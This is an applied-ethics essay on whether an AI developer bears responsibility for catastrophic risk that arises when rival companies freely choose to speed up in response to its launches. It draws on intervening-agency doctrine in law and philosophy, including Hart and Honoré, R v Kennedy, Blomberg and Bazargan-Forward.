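# Responsibility for AI risk that arises through rivals' free choices

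## How a rival's choice comes between a developer and a risk

Responsibility for AI risk that arises through rivals' free choices is a problem in applied ethics, closely related to problems in criminal law and the law of negligence. A handful of companies compete to build the most capable AI systems, and many researchers, including some inside those companies, think such systems could cause a catastrophe, either a failure on a vast scale or the loss of human control over the systems. When one company founds a laboratory, releases a model or demonstrates a new capability, a competitor may decide in response to move faster and accept more danger than it had planned. If that decision makes a catastrophe more likely, the competitor bears some responsibility, but people disagree about whether the company that moved first does too.

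OpenAI's founding is a well-documented case. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2010 to develop general-purpose AI, and Google bought it in 2014, according to Quartz's *What is Google DeepMind*. Sam Altman and Elon Musk were among the founders of OpenAI in December 2015. Their emails from that year show that they worried Google and DeepMind would get to advanced AI first. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, and a year later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI group, to form the laboratory that competes with OpenAI today.

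### The chain in four steps

Call the company that moves first the first developer, and the competitor that reacts the responding rival. The added risk comes about like this:

1. The first developer acts. It founds a laboratory, publishes a method, releases a model or shows what a model can do. (A first developer whose act is joining the field is an entrant.)
2. A rival learns of the act.
3. The rival freely chooses to speed up or to take more risk.
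4. The risk of catastrophe rises.

The chain of events from a developer's action, through a rival's choice, to a risk can fail at any step. If a company trains a model and keeps it secret, rivals can't react until they hear about it, although a rumour sometimes prompts them as much as a launch would. A rival that does hear about it may not respond.

"Freely", in the third step, means that the rival knows roughly what it is doing, that nobody forces it, and that it could do otherwise. A rival can choose freely in this sense even under great pressure. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, quotes Musk as saying that AI companies "kind of have to race" because competitors will otherwise crush them. The pressure he describes is commercial. A company that declines to race loses money and standing, but it can decline. The *International AI Safety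 Report 2026* (2026) describes the same pressure on developers, who risk losing market share to less cautious competitors if they delay a release for extra testing. There is also some experimental evidence that this pressure affects choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, and those who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often. So a rival's choice may well depend on what the first developer has just done, even though the choice remains the rival's own.

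The fourth step, from acceleration to added risk, does not always hold. Acceleration means that a rival reaches a capability or releases a product sooner than it otherwise would have, which leaves people less time to make AI safe. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds an economic model in which safety knowledge accumulates month by month and lowers the danger at every later level of capability. With Gan's illustrative numbers, a year of safety research cuts that later danger to about 36 per cent of what it would have been, and a faster schedule leaves fewer months for that research. But in the same model, going slower adds risk if danger comes at a constant rate from having powerful systems in use and none comes from the jumps between one generation of systems and the next. Going slower then lengthens the exposure before AI surpasses human scientists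 in every field, the point at which Gan stops counting danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions more generally that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. Anyone who holds a first developer responsible for added risk therefore has to show both that a rival sped up and that speeding up increased the danger.

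Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, calls a harm "agentially mediated" if it meets three conditions. First, one person's act significantly raises the probability that a second person will voluntarily do something that causes the harm. Second, without the first person's act, the second person would not have done it and the harm would not have occurred. Third, the first person knows both of these things or is in a position to know them. Someone who lends a car to a friend for an illegal street race meets all three conditions if the friend then hits a pedestrian. The friend is the intervening agent, whose free act comes between the earlier act and the harm. Bazargan-Forward's definition is for harms that have happened. An AI catastrophe has not happened and may never happen, so in the AI case the conditions have to apply to the rise in risk. The second condition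 is the most demanding because it requires a claim about what a rival would have done if the first developer had not acted.

### Mediated risk and direct risk

Mediated risk is risk that a developer's act adds only through another agent's choice. Direct risk comes from the developer's own systems, for example when its model helps someone make a weapon or escapes the developer's control. A developer could add much more of one than the other. A laboratory with excellent safeguards and a very impressive product might add almost no direct risk but lead four competitors to rush their own development.

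Suppose, using invented figures, that a release makes a rival 30 percentage points more likely to speed up, and that the rival's speeding up would make catastrophe one percentage point more likely. The release then adds 0.3 percentage points of mediated risk through that rival. Bazargan-Forward multiplies probabilities in the same way, and points out that the earlier agent will often have imposed less risk than the later one, since the later agent might not have acted. With several rivals, the earlier agent can impose more risk than any one of them. If the release has the same effect on five rivals and their contributions add up, it adds 1.5 percentage points, while each rival adds one by speeding up.

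Mediated risk is defined by whose choices produce it, whereas what economists call an externality is a cost that falls on people other than the one who creates it. Gan's central point is about an externality, since each laboratory gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Gan's model also allows for mediated risk. When one laboratory slows to the pace that would be best for all of them together, its rivals slow part of the way too, so its earlier speed had been adding risk through them. Gan warns that this response depends on how the prize for winning works and that rivals need not reinforce another's restraint.

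Developers' published safety policies deal almost entirely with direct risk, meaning what a developer's own models might do or help somebody do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* tabulates the risks that twelve developers' frameworks covered, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and loss of control. None of the entries is a competitor's reaction. Catalogues of AI risk treat racing as a condition of the whole field. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, has a category for "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states racing for advantage become more likely to release unsafe systems. This category does not show how much of the danger any one company adds by prompting others to race.

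### Four things "responsible" can mean

Some of the disagreement over first developers is about what "responsibility" means. The encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* retells a story by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart about a sea captain who loses his ship. The captain says the winter storms were responsible for the loss, but a court finds him criminally responsible for his negligence, and in a separate civil case he is held responsible for the loss of life and property. Hart used the story in 1968 to separate four senses of the word. Vincent, in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, distinguishes six and uses them to identify common sources of disputes about responsibility. Four of these six senses matter most for rivals in AI.

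A developer may have *caused* the added risk, in the sense that a storm causes a shipwreck. It may have *acted wrongly*, by doing something it had a duty not to do. It may be *blameworthy*, meaning that it is fitting to blame it for the act or the outcome. By blame, Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, chiefly means the anger of others and the agent's own guilt. The developer may also be *liable*, meaning that it owes compensation or prevention, or that others may impose burdens on it for those purposes without wronging it.

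Whether a developer caused damage, acted wrongly, deserves blame and must pay are separate questions, and their answers can differ. In an imagined case, two laboratories, Alder and Birch, have each promised to give thirty days' notice before showing any model above a certain level of capability. Under the agreement, anyone who breaks it, knowingly or not, must pay towards repairing the damage. Alder hires a reputable auditor, who makes an undetectable mistake and certifies a model as below that level when it is above it. Alder shows the model without notice. Birch panics, cancels two months of safety tests and releases a system that disables a hospital network. Alder caused the damage in the thin sense that Birch would have finished its tests if Alder had not shown the model. Alder also acted wrongly, because it broke its promise. It is hard to see why anyone should blame Alder, which took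 every reasonable care, but it is still liable under the agreement and must pay. If Alder's directors had instead hidden the model's true scores, and Birch had already cancelled its tests for reasons of its own, the directors would deserve blame for what they did but would have caused none of the damage.

Bazargan-Forward gives an example in which someone causes a harm she foresaw without being morally responsible for it. A woman in a neighbourhood full of muggers goes out for ice cream, knowing that someone will probably rob her, and someone does. She could have prevented the robbery by staying at home, yet she is not morally responsible for the wrong the muggers do to her. The example offers an AI company only limited reassurance, because the woman exposes herself to harm, whereas a developer who provokes a rival into acting exposes everybody else.

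After a catastrophe that killed most people, there might be nobody left to pay compensation or receive it. Bazargan-Forward's idea of potential liability covers a similar case. A gun dealer who sells to a suspected assassin remains potentially liable for a bystander's death even if the victim leaves nobody to compensate, because the dealer bears some responsibility and only circumstances make payment pointless. Liability for catastrophic AI risk would therefore have to apply mostly before any harm occurs, as a duty to spend money, share information or slow down to prevent it.

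### Enabling and provoking

A first developer can influence a rival in two ways. It *enables* the rival by supplying a means that the rival lacked. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, a neural network design that OpenAI later used to build its GPT models. It *provokes* the rival by giving it a reason to act that it would not otherwise have had. A company that was content to develop a technology slowly may speed up when a competitor appears that could take its customers or its place in history.

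To tell whether a developer enabled or provoked a rival, it helps to ask what the rival lacked. Enabling gives the know-how to a rival that already wanted to go faster, while provoking gives a reason to hurry to one that already knew how. Acts often do some of both. A public demonstration, for example, shows rivals that something is possible, which saves them a search, and also shows them a prize they might lose.

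The distinction helps separate accusations that are often made together. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026), writing as a former employee of the AI company Anthropic, accuses it of having significantly accelerated the AI race by pushing the frontier itself, by speeding up China through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and by putting competitive pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself. Pushing the frontier is Anthropic's own doing and raises direct risk, however rivals respond. Distillation is enabling, though unwilling if the copying happens without permission. The pressure on OpenAI and Google is provocation. These are one insider's judgements, and each would need its own evidence: what Anthropic's models can do, what Chinese developers took from them, and what OpenAI and Google would have done without Anthropic.

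It is unsettled whether enabling and provoking differ morally. Bazargan-Forward suspects that they do but sets the matter aside. In Blomberg's main example, one man gives another a reason to kill. Stringer wants Mouzone dead, so he tells Omar, truthfully, that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved. Omar is dangerous and already has the gun and the skill, so he lacks only a motive. He freely decides to kill Mouzone, as Stringer expected. Many readers will feel that Stringer shares the blame. But Stringer wanted the killing, whereas an AI developer will hardly ever want its rival to be reckless and may dread it.

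A rival's choice also intervenes when one state provokes another. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they urge the United States to avoid provoking a race. If they are right about China, American haste could give Beijing a reason to hurry that it does not yet have.

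### Two questions, and a different defence

The first question is whether the rival's free choice screens the first developer, that is, removes or reduces its responsibility. Law has a long-standing doctrine on this, *novus actus interveniens* ("a new intervening act"), under which a later free act can break the causal chain from an earlier one. Screening might be complete or partial. It might also work for some senses of "responsible" but not others, so that the rival's choice relieved the first developer of blame but left it obliged to help with prevention.

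The other, narrower question is whether an entrant is responsible for the acceleration it provokes. Even if free choices never screened anyone from responsibility, this question would remain open. Joining an industry is normally permissible, and new firms often unsettle old ones without doing anything wrong. The entrant may also have been unable to foresee the reaction, or had good reasons to enter in spite of it. Conversely, if the rival's choice did screen the entrant completely, the entrant would still be responsible for the direct risk of whatever it built.

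Developers also often argue that somebody else would have built the technology anyway. This defence is separate from screening, which appeals to a rival's free choice. A company that relies on screening can admit that it caused a rival to speed up, but say that speeding up was the rival's decision, whereas a company that says someone else would have done it denies that its act made a difference. Either defence can be available without the other. If the only danger comes from a developer's own model, no rival's choice intervenes, but the developer can still argue that another company would have built an equally dangerous model that month. If the developer has a single rival, which would have stayed idle for decades without the provocation, the developer can't claim that someone else would have done it, but can still appeal to the rival's free choice.

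The claim that someone else would have built a system anyway also needs a date. Even if someone else would have built it eventually, the entrant may have brought it forward by several years, and the entrant is responsible for that acceleration if it is responsible for anything.

Freese (2026), in *Competition Is Not an Excuse*, treats "somebody else will do it if I don't" as a reason for regulation, because governments make common rules for cases where competitors can punish a firm for behaving well. This is a fair answer to a company that cites its rivals to oppose a law. But it leaves open what a company owes while there is no such law. A developer might consistently support the law, keep building until it passes, and maintain that its own restraint would have changed nothing.

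## The principle that a free choice breaks the chain of responsibility

*Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, is the best-known defence of the view that somebody else's free choice can end a person's responsibility for what follows. It compares cases like these. A man throws a lighted cigarette into dry brush, a breeze revives the dying flame, and the forest burns down. Most people would say that the man burned the forest. If instead a second person pours petrol on the dying flame, most people would say that the second person burned the forest, even though the fire still needed the cigarette. An AI company that answers its critics by saying that its rival chose to speed up is claiming the position of the first man in the petrol case.

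### Hart and Honoré's conditions

*Causing trouble* (2007), a commentary on an English manslaughter case, quotes a formula from Hart and Honoré's second edition. Under this formula, a second person's free, deliberate and informed intervention normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility if the second intends to exploit the situation the first created and the two are not acting in concert.

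To count as "free" here, an act must be "fully" voluntary, according to a course handout on the book, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 12 Hart and Honoré, selections from Causation in the Law*. It isn't if the person lacks control of their muscles, acts under duress, has no fair choice, or is trying to escape a predicament that the first person created. "Deliberate" rules out reflex and panic, since someone who jumps from a moving car to escape an attacker has hardly weighed the decision. "Informed" means that the person knows what they are doing, unlike a nurse who injects poison from a bottle that someone else has labelled as medicine. People who act in concert are carrying out a shared plan, so neither can avoid responsibility by citing the other's choice. The person with the petrol exploits the situation by finding a small flame and using it to burn a forest.

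Hart and Honoré allowed exceptions. A first person may remain responsible after providing an opportunity that people commonly exploit for harm, or after giving the second person a reason to act by bribing, advising or persuading them. The second exception does not clearly cover a first developer whose product launch provokes its competitors. The launch gives them a reason to act, but it does not urge them to do anything, as a bribe would.

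The principle matters outside the courts because Hart and Honoré argued that legal judgements about causes rest on distinctions people already make in ordinary life (Lipton, *Causation Outside the Law*, 1992). Experimental psychology gives them some support. Summers's *Commonsense Causation in the Law* reviews recent work and finds good evidence that people pick out causes as Hart and Honoré described, by looking for what was abnormal and for what somebody chose.

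People might all think this way and still be mistaken. In *Responsibility and causation* (Green 2013), notes from a philosophy of law class, a student asks why Hart and Honoré did not apply the same test to the breeze and the petrol, by asking how normal each intervention was. If strangers with petrol were as common in the woods as wind, it would be hard to excuse the man with the cigarette. Green agrees that people commonly see an intentional act as special but is not sure they are right.

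### R v Kennedy (No 2)

English law has applied the principle very strictly. In 1996 Marco Bosque asked a man named Kennedy, who lived in the same hostel, for something to make him sleep. Kennedy told him to take care that he did not go to sleep permanently, then prepared a dose of heroin and handed him the syringe. Bosque injected himself and died. The Court of Appeal upheld Kennedy's conviction for manslaughter, then asked the House of Lords, at that time the country's highest court, when a supplier is guilty of manslaughter if the user freely takes the drug and dies. The Lords replied in 2007: "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult never." The Court of Appeal in *R v Burgess* (2008) called this answer "very clear and simple".

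Lord Bingham started from the assumption that people have free will. The criminal law makes exceptions for the young and the vulnerable, and for duress, necessity, deception and mistake, but none of these applied to Bosque, who could have declined the syringe. His choice to inject himself was a *novus actus interveniens*, so Kennedy had not caused his death. The Lords also disapproved the earlier conviction of a man named Rogers, who had held a belt round another man's arm as a tourniquet while that man injected himself. The injection was still the user's own act despite this help, though Bingham accepted that two people might sometimes give an injection together.

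Kennedy was still responsible for supplying the heroin, which was unlawful whatever Bosque did with it. He escaped responsibility for the death partly because of how the law treats accomplices. Someone who helps another person commit a crime can share the guilt without having caused anything, but injecting oneself with heroin was not a crime in Britain, so there was no crime for Kennedy to be an accomplice to. *Causing trouble* points out that the same facts could lead to a manslaughter conviction in a country where using the drug is an offence. A rival that speeds up usually breaks no law either, so a first developer is in much the same position as Kennedy.

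Some legal scholars think the Lords were wrong to apply the principle to Bosque. Cherkassky finds that the decision does not match the principles courts had established for intervening acts. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) objects that an addict craving his next dose is a strange model of free and deliberate choice, since philosophers often use such a person as the standard example of someone who is not free. This objection does not help anyone who wants to hold a first developer responsible, because a competing laboratory has directors, lawyers and weeks to think. If Bosque's choice was free enough to relieve Kennedy of responsibility, a laboratory's choice should be free enough to relieve the first developer.

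### Why a free act might break the chain

One argument is that nothing causes a free act in the way that one event causes another. The criminal lawyer Glanville Williams, whom Bingham quoted, contrasted persuading a person with putting a kettle on a stove. I can urge you to do something, tell you that you will benefit and make it much more likely that you will do it, but I do not cause you to do it as the stove causes the water to boil. Kadish (1997), in *Reckless Complicity*, calls this strand of legal thought "self-determinism" and regards it as mainly conceptual. On this view, earlier events may influence a person's act, but the person's own will produces it.

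The philosopher Jimmy Doyle took the idea further after the London bombings of July 2005, when critics said that Tony Blair had helped to cause them by invading Iraq. Doyle replied that the cause of a human action is an agent and never an earlier event, so Blair could not have caused what the bombers did. Bertram (2005), in *Jimmy Doyle on human agency*, objects that historians and economists constantly explain one person's action by another's, and that books on the causes of the world wars would need rewriting if Doyle were right. A first developer who relied on Doyle's argument would face a similar objection, since companies plan their launches partly around how competitors will respond.

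Doyle also conceded that people are responsible for more than they cause. Someone who tempts, incites or predictably enrages another person can bear some responsibility for what that person then does, and those who incite terrorism bear some because they culpably make it more likely. So even if a rival is the only cause of its decision, a developer that made the decision more likely may still bear some responsibility for it.

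Glanville Williams had a better argument, which does not depend on free acts being uncaused. He granted that scientists can study the causes of human behaviour, and that judges may even consider them when sentencing. His "autonomy doctrine" is a rule for assigning responsibility. Under it, only the last person to exercise free choice, along with any accomplices, is responsible for the result. People answer for their own acts because they are sovereign over them.

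Kadish describes the ethic of individualism behind such a rule as the belief that people's freedom to act within the law should not depend on the wrongs others might commit. This belief is the most persuasive defence of screening in AI. Suppose a careful laboratory has built a useful model and tested it well, and the only serious objection to releasing it is that a reckless competitor will panic. If the laboratory must hold back for that reason, the most reckless company in the industry can control what all the others may do by being reckless. It loses that control if each company answers only for its own conduct.

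I think this is a strong argument against a general duty to hold back. It is a weaker argument for complete screening, because a developer can bear some responsibility for a rival's reaction without being forbidden to act. It might only have to count the expected reaction among the harms of a release, and sometimes the benefits will be larger. Kadish, who attributes the law's attitude to this ethic, himself calls the ethic deeply ingrained but "normatively problematic".

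The philosopher Alan Gewirth drew an even sharper line between one person's responsibility and another's. *Philosopher's Corner*, a column from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, explains his principle of the intervening action with a case in which terrorists threaten to destroy a city with a nuclear weapon unless a man tortures his mother. Gewirth held that the son must refuse. If the terrorists then destroy the city, they are responsible and the son is not, because their choice comes between his refusal and the deaths. The column extends the principle to provocation, holding that a woman who discovers her husband's infidelity and kills his lover is solely responsible for the killing.

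The column also argues that responsibility for a free act cannot be shared. If the son bore some of it, the terrorists would bear less than the whole, which would wrongly excuse them in part for mass murder. But one person's responsibility need not reduce another's. When a man hires a killer, nobody thinks the killer less guilty because the client is guilty too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* makes a similar point about causes, that the killer's contribution to the death is the same as it would be if the client did not exist. Blomberg and Bazargan-Forward likewise reject the idea that a later agent's responsibility must leave none for an earlier agent.

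Gewirth's case also differs from a product launch. The son can prevent the explosion only by violating his mother's rights, whereas a laboratory can avoid provoking a rival by waiting, which violates no one's rights. The case supports the claim that people need not do wrong to stop others from doing worse. It gives much less support to someone who had a harmless alternative and didn't take it.

Bernard Williams, a moral philosopher, reached a more moderate view in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). He attacked "negative responsibility", the idea that people are just as responsible for what they allow or fail to prevent as for what they bring about themselves. In his most famous example, a traveller named Jim comes upon a captain whose subordinate, Pedro, is about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim will shoot one. If Jim refuses, Pedro will kill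 all twenty. Williams thought it misleading to say that Jim would then have killed them by means of Pedro, since Pedro would have killed them for his own reasons.

Even so, Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot. He believed that a person has a special relation to their own deeds, which utilitarianism leaves out, but that other people's deeds still matter when someone decides what to do. A first developer can conclude from this that it is less responsible for its rival's haste than for its own. It can't conclude much more, especially since it acted, whereas negative responsibility concerns what people let happen.

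Someone who causes harm through another person's choice can also be excused without claiming that the choice broke the causal chain. Katz (1994), in *Proximate Cause in Michael Moore's Act and Crime*, discusses an American official, Alison, on a hijacked plane whose hijackers are shooting Americans one by one. Alison covers the government seal on her briefcase with a Libyan airline's sticker, and the hijackers pass her by and shoot the next American. Katz says that Alison knowingly caused a death but is not liable for it, because she was entitled to duck the threat. So people who judge someone in such a case innocent may do so because they think she was permitted to act, rather than because they think the hijackers' choice was an intervening cause. This permission would not easily extend to an entrant, because Alison avoids a threat that already exists, while an entrant may give its rival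 a new reason to hurry.

### A responding rival under each condition

A rival's decision to speed up will usually count as free in the everyday sense, because it could accept a smaller market share instead. Glanville Williams set a stricter test, under which a later person replaces an earlier one as the responsible party only if the later person is not acting under "intimidation or other pressure or stress resulting from the defendant's ...". If commercial pressure counts, a rival that hurries because of a competitor's launch fails this test, and its choice would not shield the competitor from responsibility. But Williams probably had threats in mind, and a rule that made every competitive decision unfree would be too broad.

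There is rarely any doubt that a rival's choice is deliberate, since companies make plans, hold meetings and approve budgets before they change course. It is harder to tell whether the choice is informed, because nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is. Bosque did not know his odds of dying either, but he knew that he was taking heroin, and Kennedy had warned him that it could kill him. By that standard, a leading laboratory that has heard the warnings about advanced AI is informed enough.

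A rival could still lack information about the first developer. *Novus Actus and Beyond* describes the case of Field, who befriended someone, became a beneficiary of his will and encouraged him to drink a great deal of whisky, hoping it would kill him. The victim knew what whisky was, but the trial judge told the jury that the victim's decision to drink was not informed unless he knew what Field intended. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. *Novus Actus and Beyond* calls the judge's direction surprising, since Field's intention did not change the drink. In AI, a staged demonstration would be a clearer case of missing information. If a company fakes a result and a rival cancels its safety tests to catch up, the rival has based its choice on a lie, and the company can't use that choice to escape responsibility.

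Competitors rarely plan their acceleration together, so the condition that the two parties not act in concert will generally hold. The requirement that the second person intend to exploit the situation is harder to meet. The person with the petrol wants a fire, but a responding rival wants customers, or to be first, rather than a catastrophe, and its staff may sincerely believe that the world is safer if they win.

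If exploiting the situation means using it to bring about the harm, almost no rival will satisfy the condition, and Hart and Honoré's principle will hardly ever protect a first developer. If it means taking advantage of what the first developer did, whatever the aim, some rivals will satisfy it. A company that builds a product with a competitor's published method has exploited an opportunity, while one that hurries for fear of losing customers is reacting to a setback. On this second reading, the formula protects a developer that enabled its rival better than one that provoked it.

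Kennedy's case suggests a reading of the principle that would excuse first developers more easily. Bosque meant to inject himself and go to sleep, not to die, yet the Lords quoted Hart and Honoré's formula and found that he had broken the chain. Perhaps the second person need only intend the dangerous act, and a rival does intend to release its model sooner. But Bosque risked his own life, and respect for his autonomy is a reason to hold him responsible for the consequences. A rival risks the lives of people who did not choose the risk, and respect for their autonomy is no reason to excuse anybody. I therefore doubt that Kennedy's case alone justifies applying the principle to a rival's release.

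### Reckless, negligent and mistaken rivals

Rivals do not intend catastrophe, so it matters how screening applies when the second agent has a lesser fault, or none. A reckless rival knows that it is taking a substantial and unjustifiable risk and goes ahead. In this case, criminal law considerably favors the first developer. As Kadish explains, English and American law commonly punish people for harm they recklessly cause, but generally not for recklessly helping someone else commit a crime.

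Kadish doubts that the difference is justified. Glanville Williams had imagined a father who gives his son the car keys so that he can fetch petrol, aware that the boy may go for a joyride. Williams would not convict the father of reckless driving, because the father was reckless with keys and the son with a car. Kadish makes the story worse. The son is a beginner with no aptitude and an alarming taste for wild risks, the father knows it, and the son kills someone. Kadish sees no good reason to say that the father lacks the fault required for manslaughter. He expects most people to blame the father less than the son, but thinks this calls for a lighter sentence and not an acquittal. (He does not want legislatures to act on the argument, because he thinks America overuses its criminal law already.)

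Kadish's father supplied the means, whereas a launch may supply only a motive. Still, the story helps distinguish two developers that complete screening would treat alike. A developer that launches knowing that its competitor cut safety tests short the last time it fell behind is much more like the father than one that has no reason to think its competitor will behave badly.

The first developer has less legal protection when its rival is merely negligent, failing to notice a danger it should have noticed. Simester (2017), in *Causation in (Criminal) Law*, compares two stabbings. In *Smith*, bearers dropped the wounded man twice and a medical officer gave him the wrong treatment, but he was still bleeding from the wound when he died, and the court upheld the attacker's conviction for murder. In *Jordan*, the wound had largely healed, and the victim died from a drug that the hospital knew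 he could not tolerate. Simester concludes that Jordan's stabbing was no longer a direct cause of the death. Mediated risk resembles *Jordan* in one respect, because only the rival's conduct connects the first developer to the harm, with no equivalent of the open wound in *Smith*.

*Novus Actus and Beyond* offers a closer parallel, in which a gunman uses a hostage as a shield and a police officer fires and negligently kills the hostage. The police can be liable for damages, but the courts have not treated the officer's shot as breaking the link between the gunman and the death. The gunman remains responsible even though he contributed to the death only through someone else's careless act. Unlike a company launching a product, however, he was also threatening the officer's life.

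A rival might also be innocently mistaken, having tested its model properly and missed a flaw that nobody could have found. The rival then hasn't made an informed choice to take that risk, so its choice doesn't break the chain of responsibility. If the first developer caused the mistake by deceit, the law may treat the rival as an "innocent agent". The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* classes such a person with spring-guns and man-traps, so the deceiver counts as having acted directly. If the mistake was the rival's own, the first developer may well be blameless, but only because it could not have known about the flaw either.

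Complete screening therefore gives a first developer the most protection from responsibility when its rival is most reckless. Suppose two rivals speed up because of the same launch. One knowingly skips its safety tests and adds two percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. The other is careful but makes an honest mistake and adds 0.2 points. If reckless choices screen and honest mistakes do not, the first developer is responsible for the 0.2 points but not for the two points. A defender of screening can reply that the reckless rival bears responsibility for the two points, which is reasonable as a rule about whom to blame afterwards. But a developer that knows both rivals should worry about the reckless one first when deciding whether to launch.

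## Whether the first developer's responsibility survives the rival's choice

Opponents of screening think a rival's free choice can make the rival responsible without making the first developer any less responsible. Blomberg defends this view with two imagined killings. In Testimony, Stringer tells Omar about Mouzone's crime so that Omar will kill Mouzone, knowing there is a 0.8 probability that Mouzone will die as a result. In Lone Killer, Stringer tracks Mouzone down and shoots at him with a handgun, again with a 0.8 probability that Mouzone will die. Mouzone dies in both cases. Most people would readily blame Stringer for the killing in Lone Killer. Blomberg argues that Stringer can be just as much to blame in Testimony, even though Omar freely chose to kill Mouzone.

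### The symmetry argument

The argument has six steps:

1. People are responsible for what they directly control, such as a decision or the movement of a finger, if they act freely, know what they are doing, grasp its moral significance, can feel and understand emotions like guilt, and act on motives that nobody planted in them by bypassing their reason.
2. They are also blameworthy for the act if it is wrong and shows ill will, indifference or a lack of concern for others.
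3. If the act causes an outcome in roughly the way they intended and foresaw, they are responsible for the outcome as well. If that intention and foresight helped make the act blameworthy, they are to blame for the outcome too.
4. In Lone Killer, Stringer moves his finger and meets all these conditions.
5. In Testimony, he moves his lips and tongue and meets them all again.
6. He is therefore to blame for the killing in both cases, and nothing about Omar's part in it makes him less so.

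The third step matters most. Once Stringer has pulled the trigger, he can't control where the bullet goes, and a passing bird could stop it. People still blame him for the death and not just for moving his finger. If he can be blamed for a death caused by a bullet he no longer controls, Blomberg sees no reason why he can't also be blamed for what results from Omar's response, which he could predict just as well.

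Omar is to blame too. Blomberg calls both men "fully" blameworthy, meaning that neither has an excuse and each man's blame is proportional to the badness he intended and foresaw. Blomberg rejects the "pie model", in which every killing comes with a fixed amount of blame to share out, so that blaming both men fully would be double counting. Michael Zimmerman's *Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility* (1985) is among the works Blomberg cites against that model.

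To resist the argument, a defender of screening has to find a relevant difference between Omar and the gun. Perhaps Stringer can cause a gun to fire but can't cause a free decision. Blomberg replies with a case in which Stringer poisons Mouzone's food and Omar has the antidote. It is up to Omar whether the poison kills Mouzone, but if he withholds the antidote, the poison still causes the death. Likewise, Stringer's words can be a cause of a killing even if it was up to Omar whether they led to one.

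Another possible difference is that people are less dependable than guns. Omar might see a police car outside Mouzone's house and go home. Philosophers call a causal connection robust if it would have held even in somewhat different circumstances. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias hold that a person is responsible for a result only if their behaviour was its most robust cause, and that would usually be Omar's behaviour rather than Stringer's. Blomberg imagines a murderer who kills with Rube Goldberg machines, elaborate contraptions that a small disturbance would ruin. If the murderer knows that the machine will work, its fragility is no defence. Blomberg, again citing Zimmerman, argues that responsibility depends on whether the agent can foresee the result. Experiments by Guy Grinfeld and colleagues suggest that people hold an agent more responsible when the causal connection is robust. But robust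 connections are also easier to predict, and Blomberg notes that the experiments did not separate robustness from predictability.

A first developer's influence on its rivals is often fragile, because a rival that would have rushed may lose an investor or run short of chips. If responsibility depends on foresight, a developer that could not have predicted its rival's response has a good excuse. That excuse rests on the developer's ignorance, not the rival's freedom, so a developer that knows its rival very well can't use it.

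Blomberg assumes throughout that luck in how things turn out can affect what people are to blame for. Those who reject this assumption blame people only for what they directly control, so for them whether the bullet hits Mouzone is as irrelevant as whether Omar shoots him. Their view does little to help a defender of screening, because it makes a developer's blame depend only on its decision to launch and what it expected at the time. The rival's later choice cannot increase or reduce that blame.

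A variant in which Stringer lies further supports the symmetry argument. In Deception, Mouzone is innocent and Stringer frames him with fabricated evidence, again expecting Omar to kill him. Many people who would excuse Stringer in Testimony will blame him here, though his aim and his ability to predict Omar are the same. A defender of treating the cases differently can answer that the lie makes Omar's choice less than fully informed. That may make Omar less blameworthy, but without the pie model it is not clear why it should make Stringer more blameworthy. Stringer also does wrong by lying to Omar and framing an innocent man, but these additional wrongs do not explain why he should escape blame for the killing when he tells the truth.

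Even if the symmetry argument succeeds, it covers only people who intend the wrong that someone else commits. Blomberg chose such a case because he thought it gave his thesis the most intuitive support. He finds it plausible that someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another person's wrongdoing is also responsible for it, though not fully blameworthy. He does not argue for this at length. He also leaves aside people who merely let others act, and those who deserve praise for what others do.

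### Why mediation often lowers the risk

Bazargan-Forward's three conditions for an agentially mediated harm, which the lender of the car for the street race meets, can apply to people who do not intend the harm. They require only that the first person know, or be in a position to know, what the second may do, so they also cover carelessness. In one of his cases, a construction worker negligently leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. In another, the worker forgets to lock the parking brake although gales are forecast, and the wind pushes the bulldozer backwards into something. The vandal makes the worker contribute to damage he never wanted, but so does the wind, and Bazargan-Forward therefore holds that this does not in itself make the worker's mistake any less bad.

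One reason to judge the first person more leniently is that the first act usually adds less risk than the second. If leaving the keys makes a joyride 20 percentage points more likely, and a joyride has a 50 per cent chance of causing damage, the worker adds ten percentage points of risk, while the vandal who climbs in adds 50. The two probabilities multiply in the same way when a launch may or may not prompt a rival.

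But the same discount applies when the wind, rather than a vandal, moves the bulldozer. If forgetting the brake creates a 20 per cent chance that the wind will move the bulldozer, and a moving bulldozer has a 50 per cent chance of causing damage, the worker has again added ten percentage points to the risk of damage. The discount reflects the uncertainty of the intermediate step, whether that step is a free choice or a gust of wind. If the worker were certain that a vandal was waiting to move the bulldozer, the first probability would be 100 per cent and there would be no discount, even though the vandal's choice would be just as free.

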